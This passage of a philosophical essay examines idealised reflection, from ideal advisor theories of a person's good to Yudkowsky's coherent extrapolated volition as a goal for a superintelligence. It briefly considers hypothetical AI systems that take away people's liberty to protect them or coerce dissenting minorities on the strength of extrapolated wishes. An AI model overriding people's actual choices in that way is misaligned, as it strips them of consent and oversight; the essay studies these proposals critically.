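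But the experimenters had imposed the principle on ten of these 21 groups. Support for it was stable in those groups too, so the students may have stood by it because they liked it, whether or not they had chosen it behind a veil. However, students in groups that had agreed unanimously became significantly more confident in their rankings as they worked, while those with an imposed principle did not.

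In two other experiments, reported in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), 138 participants voted on how to distribute resources in a simulated society. Their preferences shifted with their status once the veil was gone. This is some evidence against a stable conviction, but people also act against convictions that cost them money. A man may sincerely believe everyone should pay for the bus and still not pay when the machine is broken.

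### How to tell revealing from producing

To find out whether a veil reveals a conviction or produces one, researchers would need to know what each participant thought beforehand. They could ask participants about many particular cases several weeks earlier, without mentioning a veil, and use the answers to predict which principle each will choose. Asking them only to rank principles would not be enough, because people may tend to judge by a principle they have never put into words. If the veil reveals convictions, the predictions should be fairly accurate, even for people who first said they preferred another principle. If it produces them, people with very different earlier judgements should choose whichever principle the set-up favours. Answering so many questions might lead people to form a view, so some participants should go behind the veil without answering them.

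The researchers would also need to separate the effect of the veil from the effects of everything that comes with it. One group could spend the same time discussing the same principles while knowing their positions. Other groups could choose from the same full list of principles behind slightly different veils, some with equal chances of being anyone and some with no information about their chances. Afterwards, participants should learn their real positions and have to pay to keep their principle. The researchers could return months later with cases nobody had discussed, to see whether participants still judged by the principle they had chosen.

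Such a study would still have difficulty with people whose earlier judgements conflict, like the woman who runs the allotment society. She may settle on a new principle behind the veil and keep it for years without having been committed to it beforehand. The researchers could ask similar people to reflect in other ways, for instance by talking to the widow and to those on the waiting list. We could reasonably say that their convictions had committed them to a principle only if they mostly reached the same one.

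## Whether a person's idealised reflection fixes what is good for them

Principles of justice have to suit many people at once, so Rawls hides from the parties everything that distinguishes them. But working out what is good for one particular person usually requires knowing more about her. In an example from Peter Railton, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better.

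Railton, writing in 1986, imagines a second version of the traveller, Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie and the milk is not. Philosophers call this an ideal advisor theory, and its general form is:

*x* is good for *S* if and only if *S*, fully informed and reasoning well, would want the actual *S* to want *x*.

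The formula mentions the actual *S* because the actual person and the idealised one may need different things. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, retells Michael Smith's example of a man who loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would shake the winner's hand. But the furious man may well hit the winner if he goes near him, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court politely.

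Roderick Firth proposed a similar theory of right and wrong earlier, in 1952. He held that to call an act right is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passion that might sway him, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Like Rawls's parties, he cannot favour himself, but this is because he has no particular interests, whereas they don't know their own. Lonnie-Plus, by contrast, starts from Lonnie's own aims, and his advice is for Lonnie alone. Another traveller with the same illness and information might have different aims, and so a different good.

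Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Rawls, Harsanyi and Sidgwick among the philosophers who explain a person's good by what she would want if she were better informed. Sobel defends a subjectivist form of such theories, on which something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it, so her informed desires would ground her good. But the desires of Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, might only reveal Lonnie's good, because he might want Lonnie to have fluids on seeing that they are good for him.

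### Enoch's question about better conditions

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what reason a subjectivist could have for idealisation, replacing people's actual responses with those they would have under better conditions. The reason to prefer better conditions is normally obvious. A woman who wants to know the time would rather look at an accurate watch with a charged battery, because the time does not depend on her watch and a good watch is more likely to show it correctly.

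A person has reason to charge her watch's battery because the watch may otherwise run slow. If the time were whatever her watch showed, the watch could never be slow, and she would lose that reason. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the same position. If a person's desires make things good for her, there is nothing for her informed desires to get right or her uninformed ones to get wrong, so subjectivists need some other reason for preferring informed desires.

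According to Sobel, Enoch considers three other reasons. One is that informed desires might simply give the right results, such as that the milk is bad for Lonnie. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could construct many theories to fit them, and that a good theory needs something else in its favour.

A subjectivist might also point out that people idealise in ordinary life. A woman considering a job abroad, for example, tries to imagine it vividly and then trusts her feelings about it more. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, perhaps without noticing, that some things are valuable whatever they feel about them, and hope that a vivid picture will help them see which. In a comparison that Jurjako (2024) discusses in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Enoch likens the subjectivist to people who do not believe in God but think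 that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Believers who think that prophets hear God best after fasting have a reason to trust a prophet who has fasted, but it is difficult to see why fasting should matter to people who think there is no God to hear.

The remaining option for subjectivists is to admit that ordinary people believe in independent values, say that this belief is mistaken, and offer informed desires as the best replacement. Enoch concedes that his argument does not work against subjectivists who take this view. Sobel points out that many of the best-known subjectivists take it, so Enoch concedes more than he appears to.

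Enoch adds that subjectivists have a reason to prefer people's actual desires. Railton wanted to avoid an "intolerably alienating" account of a person's good, on which something could be good for her without appealing to her at all. Enoch thinks this worry concerns the person as she is, not a better-informed version of her. Subjectivists therefore face a choice. Appealing to actual desires suits their reasons for being subjectivists but gives hopeless results. Appealing to informed desires gives better results, but they have no reason for doing so that a subjectivist can accept.

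### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel replies that a subjectivist can care about getting something right without thinking that thing is a fact about value. He imagines experts finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and change the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. They can do this without knowing which flavour is which, so nobody is steering her towards a particular answer. These precautions give her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like to eat, which is a fact independent of her preferences, but a flavour is her favourite because she likes it best.

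Sobel thinks information plays the same role when someone considers how to live. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, but in one sense she does not want the marriage she would get. Sobel says informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". If something is good for a person because she wants it, a subjectivist can naturally require that she want that thing and not something she has mistaken it for.

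He also denies that idealisation has to be alienating. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it, but if she would like it, that is already a fact about her. Visitors who ask local people which restaurants are good do not feel threatened by the desires they form on hearing the answer. Sobel also responds to the suspicion that subjectivists chose informed desires to get the results they wanted. He observes that it is extremely hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so anyone trying to fix the results would have chosen something more predictable.

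This is a good answer to the example of the watch. What an option is like does not depend on anyone's desires, so a person can be right or wrong about it, and a subjectivist has a reason to want her to be right. Enoch was not persuaded. His rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts from the observation that these philosophers rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them.

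A more awkward objection is that the ice cream example may not need hypothetical desires at all. The taster already wants ice cream that she will enjoy, and she only uses the test to find out which flavour that is. Donald Hubin defends this kind of subjectivism. He counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to work out how they can get it. He can explain Bernard Williams's case of a man who asks for a gin and tonic and is unknowingly given a glass of petrol. The man has no reason to drink from the glass because he wants a gin and tonic and it does not contain one. We don't have to ask what he would want if he knew more. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, likewise argues for a simpler subjectivism than Jurjako's.

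Sobel replies that Enoch cannot use this objection, because Enoch thinks Hubin also owes an explanation of why some desires count and others do not. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not refute Hubin's view. The two kinds of subjectivism differ about what is good for someone when knowledge would give that person a new desire. Suppose a man has no interest in chamber music, but would love it for its own sake if he learned to follow the four parts of a string quartet. Hubin can say that quartets are good for the man only if they serve something he already wants, such as pleasure. An ideal advisor theory allows that they might be good for him anyway. That seems right to me about many things people come to love late in life.

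But learning to listen trains the man as well as giving him an accurate idea of quartets, and the training may have produced his love of them as much as the accuracy did. Sobel's reply explains why we should trust a desire that comes from seeing the thing as it is, but not which other changes in a person we should accept along the way. It also gives no support to conditions that many philosophers add, such as calmness or sympathy, unless these help the person understand the option better.

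### The colour of a car

Jurjako defends a broader theory about reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. On his view, a fact is a reason for someone to act if she would be disposed to act on it when rational. He compares this with a theory of colour. Light of different wavelengths can produce the same experience of colour, which leads some philosophers to conclude that colours are not simply physical properties of objects. They say a car is red because it looks red to normal people in normal light.

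Suppose a woman sees a red car under an orange street lamp and is inclined to call it blue. She has a good reason to wait for daylight before judging, even if the car's colour consists in how it looks to people. Jurjako concludes that better conditions can help us find out about something that depends on our own responses. If the woman had always thought that colours belong to the objects themselves, and then came to believe that they consist in how things look to people, she would go on checking them in the same way. He thinks Enoch has confused the question of how we find something out with the question of what it is.

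Jurjako is right about the woman and the car, but Enoch's question is also about why one set of conditions should be the standard instead of another. Suppose that work in a village begins, by local rule, when the church clock strikes eight. A labourer out of earshot has good reason to walk nearer, even though the striking itself makes it time to start. His reason for walking nearer does not explain why the village should go by the church clock instead of the station clock. For colour, Jurjako suggests that daylight counts as normal because human colour vision evolved for use in it, and not much would be lost if we had settled on candlelight. But a great deal may depend on whether a person's good is what she would want when calm or when angry. Jurjako accepts that the analogy with colour has limits, since people's desires and ways of reasoning vary far more than their colour vision.

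His main argument for idealisation is that people can be mistaken about their reasons, as the man with the glass of petrol is, and a theory has to allow for this. But many kinds of idealisation would allow for it. Even a theory on which a person's good is whatever she would want after a night without sleep would easily allow her to be mistaken about her good. So the possibility of error gives us a reason to look beyond actual desires, but not a reason to prefer one idealisation to another. Sobel's point about wanting the thing itself is more useful because it favours a particular improvement, giving the person information about the options.

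Jurjako also questions Enoch's assumption that ordinary people believe in independent values, and cites studies in which their judgements are hard to read that way. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, thinks the studies support neither side. Jurjako answers that this is enough for him, because he only needs to show that everyday talk about reasons does not require Enoch's interpretation.

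If it does require this, Jurjako is prepared to revise our ordinary thinking, as scientists have persuaded some people to revise their thinking about colour. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, objects that a red car is just as red after the revision, but that reasons might lose their authority over us if they turned out to depend on our responses. Jurjako replies that reasons would still have the authority of rationality, which he does not try to reduce to anything else. A person who drinks the petrol when she wants gin is failing by her own standards, and she can see this without believing in independent values. The reply is less convincing when, for example, someone who has no wish to be considerate asks why she should be.

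### Who decides which conditions are better

In *Naturalism and Normativity*, Milevski (2026) suspects that Jurjako's theory is circular. If correct judgements about reasons are just those a rational person would endorse under ideal conditions, there may be nothing independent to distinguish them from incorrect ones. Jurjako replies that his theory concerns what reasons are, and that how we discover them is a separate matter. This circularity is harder to avoid when we ask which conditions are ideal.

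Suppose Tom's brother stole money from their mother. When Tom is angry, he wants never to see his brother again. When he is calm, he wants to reconcile. He knows the same facts in both moods. Most people would trust the calm Tom, because anger distorts judgement. But if nothing independent of Tom's attitudes determines whether he should forgive his brother, it is unclear what the anger distorts. Perhaps calmness makes him lose sight of how badly his mother was treated. Someone who says the calm Tom is better placed to decide already has a view about what matters.

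A subjectivist might let Tom say which of his moods he trusts. But Tom may be just as torn about this. When he is angry, he thinks his calm moods are cowardly, and when he is calm, he is ashamed of his anger. Even a settled opinion would be only another of his attitudes, so the subjectivist would have to explain why it has special authority. It could also be wrong. Some people trust only the conclusions they reach after reading books their own sect approves of, and most of us would hesitate to say that those conclusions fix what is good for them.

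It would be circular to reject those books because these people would not trust them if they were better informed and reasoned well. We would be choosing the ideal conditions by asking what people would choose in ideal conditions, before we know which conditions those are. It would not help much to require that anyone who had reflected under the conditions would recommend doing so, because a sect that trained its members thoroughly would pass this test.

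The dilemma about the conditions of choice recurs here within one person. It does not show that all conditions are equally good, since Tom in either mood would say that he does not want to decide about his brother when drunk. For the reasons Sobel gives, there is also a better case for requiring information than for requiring most other conditions. But full information, taken literally, is more than any person could hold in mind, and a Tom who had it might have little in common with the man he was advising.

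A four-year-old girl would probably not want a magician at her birthday party if she knew everything her mother knows, but the magician may still be good for her. An ideal advisor theory can allow for this, because a well-informed version of the girl could want the magician for the four-year-old without wanting one for herself. This works only if the well-informed version still cares about what delights a small child, and she might find the magician embarrassing. We could add that a good advisor must sympathise with the person she advises, but we would add this because we already think the child's delight matters.

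### When the order of experiences matters

Even if everyone agreed to rely on information alone, a person's reflection might not lead to a single result. Suppose Nora can spend the next ten years sailing long distances alone or fostering children, but not both. To find out which would be better for her, we imagine a version of her who experiences both lives fully and has no false beliefs about either.

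Suppose she sails first. She learns to like her own company and to enjoy deciding everything for herself. Then she lives with foster children. She sees exactly what it is like, including the broken nights and the boy who, after four months, starts leaving his bedroom door open. She is glad about the boy, but most of the time she feels crowded, and she wants to go back to sea.

If she fosters first, the boy's open door becomes one of the best things that has ever happened to her. When she later goes to sea, she sees the same horizon and has the same freedom to go where she likes, but she is lonely, keeps wondering how he is, and wants to go home.

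At the end, both versions of Nora have lived both lives and know the same facts, including how things would have turned out in the other order. Yet the first would want the actual Nora to want to sail, and the second would want her to want to foster. So when we apply the formula at the start of this section and ask what Nora would want if she were fully informed, we get two answers.

This can happen because an experience not only informs a person but may also change what she notices and cares about, and so how she responds to the next one. The ice cream experts can deal with this by cleansing their palates and trying the flavours in another order, but nobody can clear away the effects of ten years at sea. In a smaller example from his earlier work, Sobel says that a person cannot get an accurate idea of all her possible first kisses by trying them, because after one of them the others would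 no longer be first kisses. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb also criticised full-information theories for assuming that a person could have a perfect forecast of every life open to her. Sobel does not claim that his reply to Enoch removes this difficulty.

We might imagine wiping Nora's memory after the first life, so that she starts the second unaffected by it. But she then has to compare the two lives. If she gets both sets of memories back, they will both affect her, and it may matter which she recovers first. If she only reads a report of each life, she has the facts but lacks the vivid acquaintance that imagining the experiences was meant to give her.

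We could instead go through every order and follow the majority. With only two lives there is no majority, but with a hundred experiences, most of the orders might leave Nora wanting to foster. This would give us a definite answer, but the actual Nora would have little reason to accept it. Sobel trusts an informed desire because it responds to the thing as it is, and the desires she forms in the other orders do that too.

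A subjectivist could accept that there is sometimes no answer. Both versions of Nora want her to leave the insurance office, so the subjectivist can say that leaving is good for her, just as Milo says that slavery is wrong because any contractors would prohibit it. But the theory doesn't answer the question Nora was asking. Idealised reflection would still be a useful standard if nearly every way of reflecting led people to the same conclusions about most things. It is hard to say how often different ways of reflecting would agree, since nobody has ever reflected with full information. The same uncertainty affects coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide an advanced AI by what humanity would want on reflection.

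A realist, who thinks that one of the two lives is better for Nora whatever she would come to want, is not much better placed to advise her. He can say that one version of her is mistaken, but he cannot tell which from what they know. So when the result of reflection depends on its order, reflection is poor evidence of what is good for someone, as well as a poor candidate for what makes it good. But the realist can still look for other evidence, while the subjectivist has already used everything that could settle the matter.

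### Whether people partly create their values

A person who defers to her informed self treats her good as something already settled that she only has to discover. The actual Nora can maintain this attitude more easily than the informed Nora can. Suppose the informed Nora is still torn between the sea and the children, and asks herself what she should want. According to the theory, she should want whatever she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. She already meets both conditions, so she has no better-informed self to defer to.

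The problem does not arise if she knows all the facts and finds that she longs for the sea. Theories that rely on likings and longings can therefore avoid it, which is one reason the ice cream example is so persuasive. But if someone is still torn after learning all the facts, they don't settle the question, and she has to make up her mind.

Some philosophers who are drawn to idealisation conclude that people must partly create their values by choosing. On this view, the versions of Nora who have lived other lives are experienced advisors, and she decides which of them to listen to. Her actual choice replaces a hypothetical one. This is closer to existentialism than to Railton, and it gives the will a much larger role than it has in Rawls, whose parties are hypothetical and could hardly choose otherwise. In Sandel's terms, Nora chooses her ends rather than discovering them.

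An actual choice can change what is good for someone. A boy of seven picks a football team because he likes the colour of the shirts, though it was not the right team for him before he picked it. Thirty years later, it is good for him when that team wins, but not when its rivals do. The choice could not have done this by itself. If he had lost interest after a week, the team's results would mean nothing to him now, and he could decide to go to the matches but not to care about them. Nora can similarly decide to foster, but not to love the children. If after some years she only resents them, having chosen this life will not make it good for her. So people create their values with the help of responses they do not control, and may have to wait to find out whether they have succeeded.

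I think Nora's choice is not arbitrary, even though nothing settles it in advance, because she has good reasons for each life and can say what they are. If she chooses to foster, she does so for the sake of the children, even though she had equally good reasons to sail. But she cannot use the choice to guide her beforehand. Someone who asks for advice and is told that she has to choose may feel that she has received none, but in Nora's case there may be no more to give.

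Her choice can still be mistaken. If she goes to sea because she wrongly believes that the fostering agency turns away single women, her choice does not make sailing the better life for her. Facts about the options limit what she can make good by choosing it, so Sobel's rationale still holds for many ordinary decisions.

On a stronger version of the view, a person may reject what her informed self would want even when every way of reflecting leads to the same desires. Suppose a kind man learns that he would become cruel if he knew everything, whatever order he learned it in. He is appalled and decides to stay as he is. Most people would think he is right. But if his informed desires fix what is good for him, he is making a mistake, so anyone who denies that he is mistaken has to give up the theory.

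A subjectivist who sides with the man has to let his present kindness outweigh anything he would come to want. The subjectivist can still use information to tell the man what things are like and how to get what he wants, but this view would be close to Hubin's, on which a person's actual desires determine his ends. A realist can give a simpler explanation, which is that cruelty is bad and the man can already see that it is. The example does not show which of them is right, but on neither account is the man's good determined by what he would want if he knew everything.

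## Whether humanity's extrapolated wishes could settle what an AI should aim at

The kind man who refuses to become cruel is only rejecting a theory about his own good. He would have more at stake if a powerful machine were about to act on his informed self's wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something close to this for all of humanity. He suggested giving a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, the goal of finding out what people would want under better conditions and acting on whatever those wishes have in common.

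### How the extrapolation works

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision and says that his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knew this would not be helping Fred by handing him an empty box. Sobel makes a similar point about wanting the thing itself.

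Under the full proposal, the AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster or better, were more the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The third condition changes more than what people know. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, but also believes hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of his extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky adds the fourth condition because people form their wishes in one another's company, which a model of each person deciding alone would miss.

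The AI would also measure how far it could rely on its results. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Wishes cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and face no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

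Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would shut down safely.

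He meant this only as a starting procedure, which would first be used to find out what procedure people would want in its place. They might choose a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Before publishing the essay, he decided that the rules about degrees of agreement probably belonged to a later stage.

### Extrapolating wishes and finding out what is right

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a form of indirect normativity. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists indirect normativity alongside direct specification, in which programmers write the values themselves, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Yudkowsky objects to direct specification because humans have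 hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them would sacrifice the rest. It might, for example, take away people's liberty to protect them from harm. The programmers may also have chosen the wrong ten and left no way to correct them.

Bostrom describes another form of indirect normativity, which he calls moral rightness. Programmers would tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. According to a blog's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), an AI that could not establish any moral truths that are not relative would fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

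An AI with this instruction can only try to discover its target. If it concludes that people may eat fish, its conclusion does not make this so, any more than a guilty verdict makes it true that the defendant committed the crime. This holds even if Milo is right about what wrongness is, because the AI would then be finding out what his contractors would prohibit. Coherent extrapolated volition allows another reading, on which the wishes themselves make an aim correct and need not match any further standard. Even on this reading, the AI's estimate of the wishes is only evidence of what they are, and may be wrong.

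The two instructions could lead an AI to act very differently. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader said they would prefer moral rightness if there were evidence that humanity's true values would lead to unacceptable suffering. Another asked what we should do if an objective morality exists and we do not care about it.

A realist has good reason to want an AI to follow such a morality, but programmers have to give the AI a question it can compute, and the word "right" is not one. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of his proposal on the reference website Arbital. What people would think right if they knew more is at least the beginning of such a question. A realist, too, could therefore accept extrapolation as a way of tracking moral truth.

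### Whether the extrapolated wishes have authority

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay seems to support two answers. He writes that all he can do about moral questions is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer". But he also writes that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

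The two statements are consistent if the first is about one person's volition and the second is about humanity's combined volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* develops the first into a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, asking what is right is like asking how many apples are on a table, except that the answer is the result of a vastly more complicated function. A person can get either answer wrong. If there were six apples and a pill made her see seven, there would still be six. If a pill made her approve of murder, murder would still be wrong, because her mind before the pill determines which function she means by "right". If a trustworthy AI told her that after enough reflection she would object to eating cows, she would learn, according to the theory, that eating cows is wrong.

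This theory clearly makes idealised reflection the ground of what is right, and it handles the pill well. It is less helpful with Nora, who reached opposite conclusions depending on which life she lived first. A count of apples comes out the same from either end of the table, but if the result of reflection depends on the order of experiences, a person's present mind does not determine a single function, and the theory needs a further rule to choose one.

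The function may also differ from person to person. If two people's functions give different results, it may be that neither person is mistaken, and the wishes they share may not be what either of them means by "right". Someone in the minority could then truthfully say that the AI was acting wrongly. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, since he says he would refuse to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them. He defends acting on the combined wishes mainly by arguing that whoever programs the first superintelligence deserves no larger say than anyone else. This moral reason for using the procedure does not come from the procedure itself. Similarly, Dworkin argued that Rawls's contract presupposes a right to equal concern.

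In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky considers what should happen if 90 per cent of people, under any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them. He suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate only those who contributed to the project and let them accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected this result too, the AI would shut down.

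The check is sensible but hard to reconcile with the view that humanity's combined wishes make an aim correct. On that view, the contributors could only be looking for malfunctions, and this example has none. They resemble Milo, who said that if his contractors permitted torture, he must have described the wrong contractors. But unlike Milo, who was trying to explain a concept, the contributors would be overruling nearly everyone alive. They may still be right, since fairness to the 90 per cent does not obviously require them to let the artificial people suffer.

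### Who chooses the rules

Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", since the programmers have to write the first rules of extrapolation. He also sees that it would be circular to ask what we would mean by wisdom if we were wiser. His solution is to begin with improvements such as knowing more, ask the better-informed people what wisdom is, and extrapolate again using their answer. This avoids the circle, but different starting rules might lead to different final rules. He accepts this as long as each would give people a good place to live, but the programmers would need their own standard to judge that.

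The rule for combining people's wishes may matter even more. In one of Bostrom's schemes, people's representatives bargain with one another, and if they reach no agreement, a random draw makes one of them dictator. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the danger in this. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best world would be good. If the best world counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, the other 99 per cent face a 99 per cent chance of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100. The draw is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than an empty world. They would therefore give up almost everything to avoid it, and the 1 per cent could take the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should use this scheme.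 He adds that people who cannot reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, should not try to carry out his own proposal.

Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would include all living human beings, partly because they can object if he leaves them out and partly because this is a simple line for people to agree on. The AI would also include animals or the dead if those humans would want that on reflection. A reader commenting on the entry replies that other lines are just as simple, such as giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived or weighting living people by their present influence. The reader adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and so seem unlikely to avoid conflict. Whether animals are included also depends entirely on humans, who may have an interest in excluding them.

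Yudkowsky's best argument for the rules is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He asks what advice he would give them and what advice they would give him. Neither side could persuade the other to build the adviser's creed into the AI, so each would tell the other to extrapolate everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky says he would delete an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, which works rather like Rawls's veil of ignorance.

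But the terrorists in this story accept the advice partly because they expect that people who knew more would embrace Islam, and he does not expect this. In the Arbital entry, he compares people who disagree in this way to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how an AI should weigh the evidence. He concedes that people will find it easier to agree on a method before they hear its answer. The scientists have a reason to trust their method, because the electron has a mass that the method is likely to find. If there is no similar fact about how to live, people lack that reason to trust reflection. Even if there is such a fact, someone who thinks that scripture reveals it will prefer scripture to reflection.

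### Acting on wishes people do not have

Yudkowsky holds that, among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. People are bad at predicting what others would want, and too eager to interfere for other people's good. A superintelligence might predict much better, but accuracy does not answer Dworkin's objection, because the owner of the painting certainly would have sold it on Monday but was not obliged to sell it on Wednesday.

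The objection has little force when Fred asks for the wrong box, because he already wants the diamond. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks how Fred would want an AI's code to look. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might not recognise the man he had become. That man's answer may be excellent, but it is hard to see why the present Fred should regard it as his own.

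Yudkowsky wanted to limit how far the AI acted on such distant wishes. He hoped it would give humanity "emergency first aid" and set a few background rules that everyone could learn, without managing individual lives. People would gradually take over by voting as they became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky prints and answers, was still uneasy that the AI could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replies that a collective procedure can decide to leave individuals alone, but one that gives each individual a separate sphere from the start can never become collective. Starting with a collective procedure therefore keeps more options open. This is a good reason for a cautious programmer to start there, but it does little to justify the coercion to someone who has heard the majority's reasons and rejects them.

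### If there is no shared wish to find

The proposal also depends on people's extrapolated wishes overlapping. Yudkowsky expects nearly everyone to agree that they don't want to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, but not to agree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent those deaths and would not interfere with people's choice of toppings. It is much less clear whether people would agree about, for example, the distribution of wealth, where Rawls thinks our convictions are weakest.

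*A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo and colleagues, December 2024) rejects the idea that people's disagreements conceal a shared goal. It starts instead from the norms people follow in different settings, such as at home, among friends or at work. An AI designed on these lines would learn which norms apply in each setting, and would not need to know what everyone would finally agree on.

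Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, do not rely on a single destination either. They want AI to help people flourish, but allow that flourishing may differ between cultures and individuals, and think that users and communities should choose the aims. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone authorises a system to help her act on her higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others set those goals for her. A woman who asks an assistant to keep her off social media after ten o'clock has actually consented to it putting her considered wishes ahead of her late-night ones. But one person's consent cannot settle what an AI should do when two communities want to use the same river differently.

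In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) addresses such conflicts by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs widely consider fair, without requiring them to agree first on the true moral theory. One way to look for them is to ask what people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance, which Weidinger and colleagues later tried on a small scale with their tree-harvesting assistant. Gabriel's approach is close to Rawls's political constructivism and has a similar difficulty with people who reject the principles.

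### Constraints that wishes cannot override

People can also agree widely on something bad. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, report a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that in some countries most do. They share Yudkowsky's preference for idealised wishes over actual ones, but object that his proposal is "volitional all the way down", because it still judges correctness by what humanity would want. They would have AI systems aim at competence within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultures could differ on anything these constraints permit, such as how to weigh the individual against the group. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly lies, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would tell them, but one that followed Kazeev and Phan's would not.

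Kazeev and Phan compare their constraints to Rawls's primary goods, because almost everyone needs accurate information, honesty and predictable rules, whatever their goals. This is a good argument for honesty as a general policy, but it is weakest for well-meant lies. Kazeev and Phan note that patients who have too much confidence in a treatment may follow it more faithfully. A lie might then serve a patient's goals better than the truth, so the usefulness of honesty cannot explain why the AI must never lie.

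They also describe the constraints as what people aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would want to deal with, but this again appeals to idealised wishes. They could instead say that deceiving people is wrong whatever anyone would want. The constraint would then rest on a moral standard independent of everyone's wishes, and they would have to defend that standard without appealing to those wishes.

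### What changes when someone carries out the procedure

If Rawls's original position gives a strange result, he can revise it without harming anyone. If a superintelligence misjudged humanity's wishes, its makers might be unable to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

A judge who is horrified by the outcome may not be able to tell whether it shows a malfunction or moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who run the procedure and are dismayed that the future it predicts has no glorious deaths in battle. He also thinks that an American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would probably recoil from interracial marriage. But if nobody checks the outcome, a malfunction goes ahead. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky concludes that the first very advanced AI should have a much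 more limited task, and that people should leave his proposal for a later one.

An AI's makers could also ask real people for their approval, which is impossible with Rawls's parties. They could ask people whether they accept the procedure before starting the AI, and ask again about particular results. Those who said yes would be giving actual consent, which Dworkin found missing from Rawls's contract. But people who approve of something today may be as badly informed as Fred was when he asked for box A.

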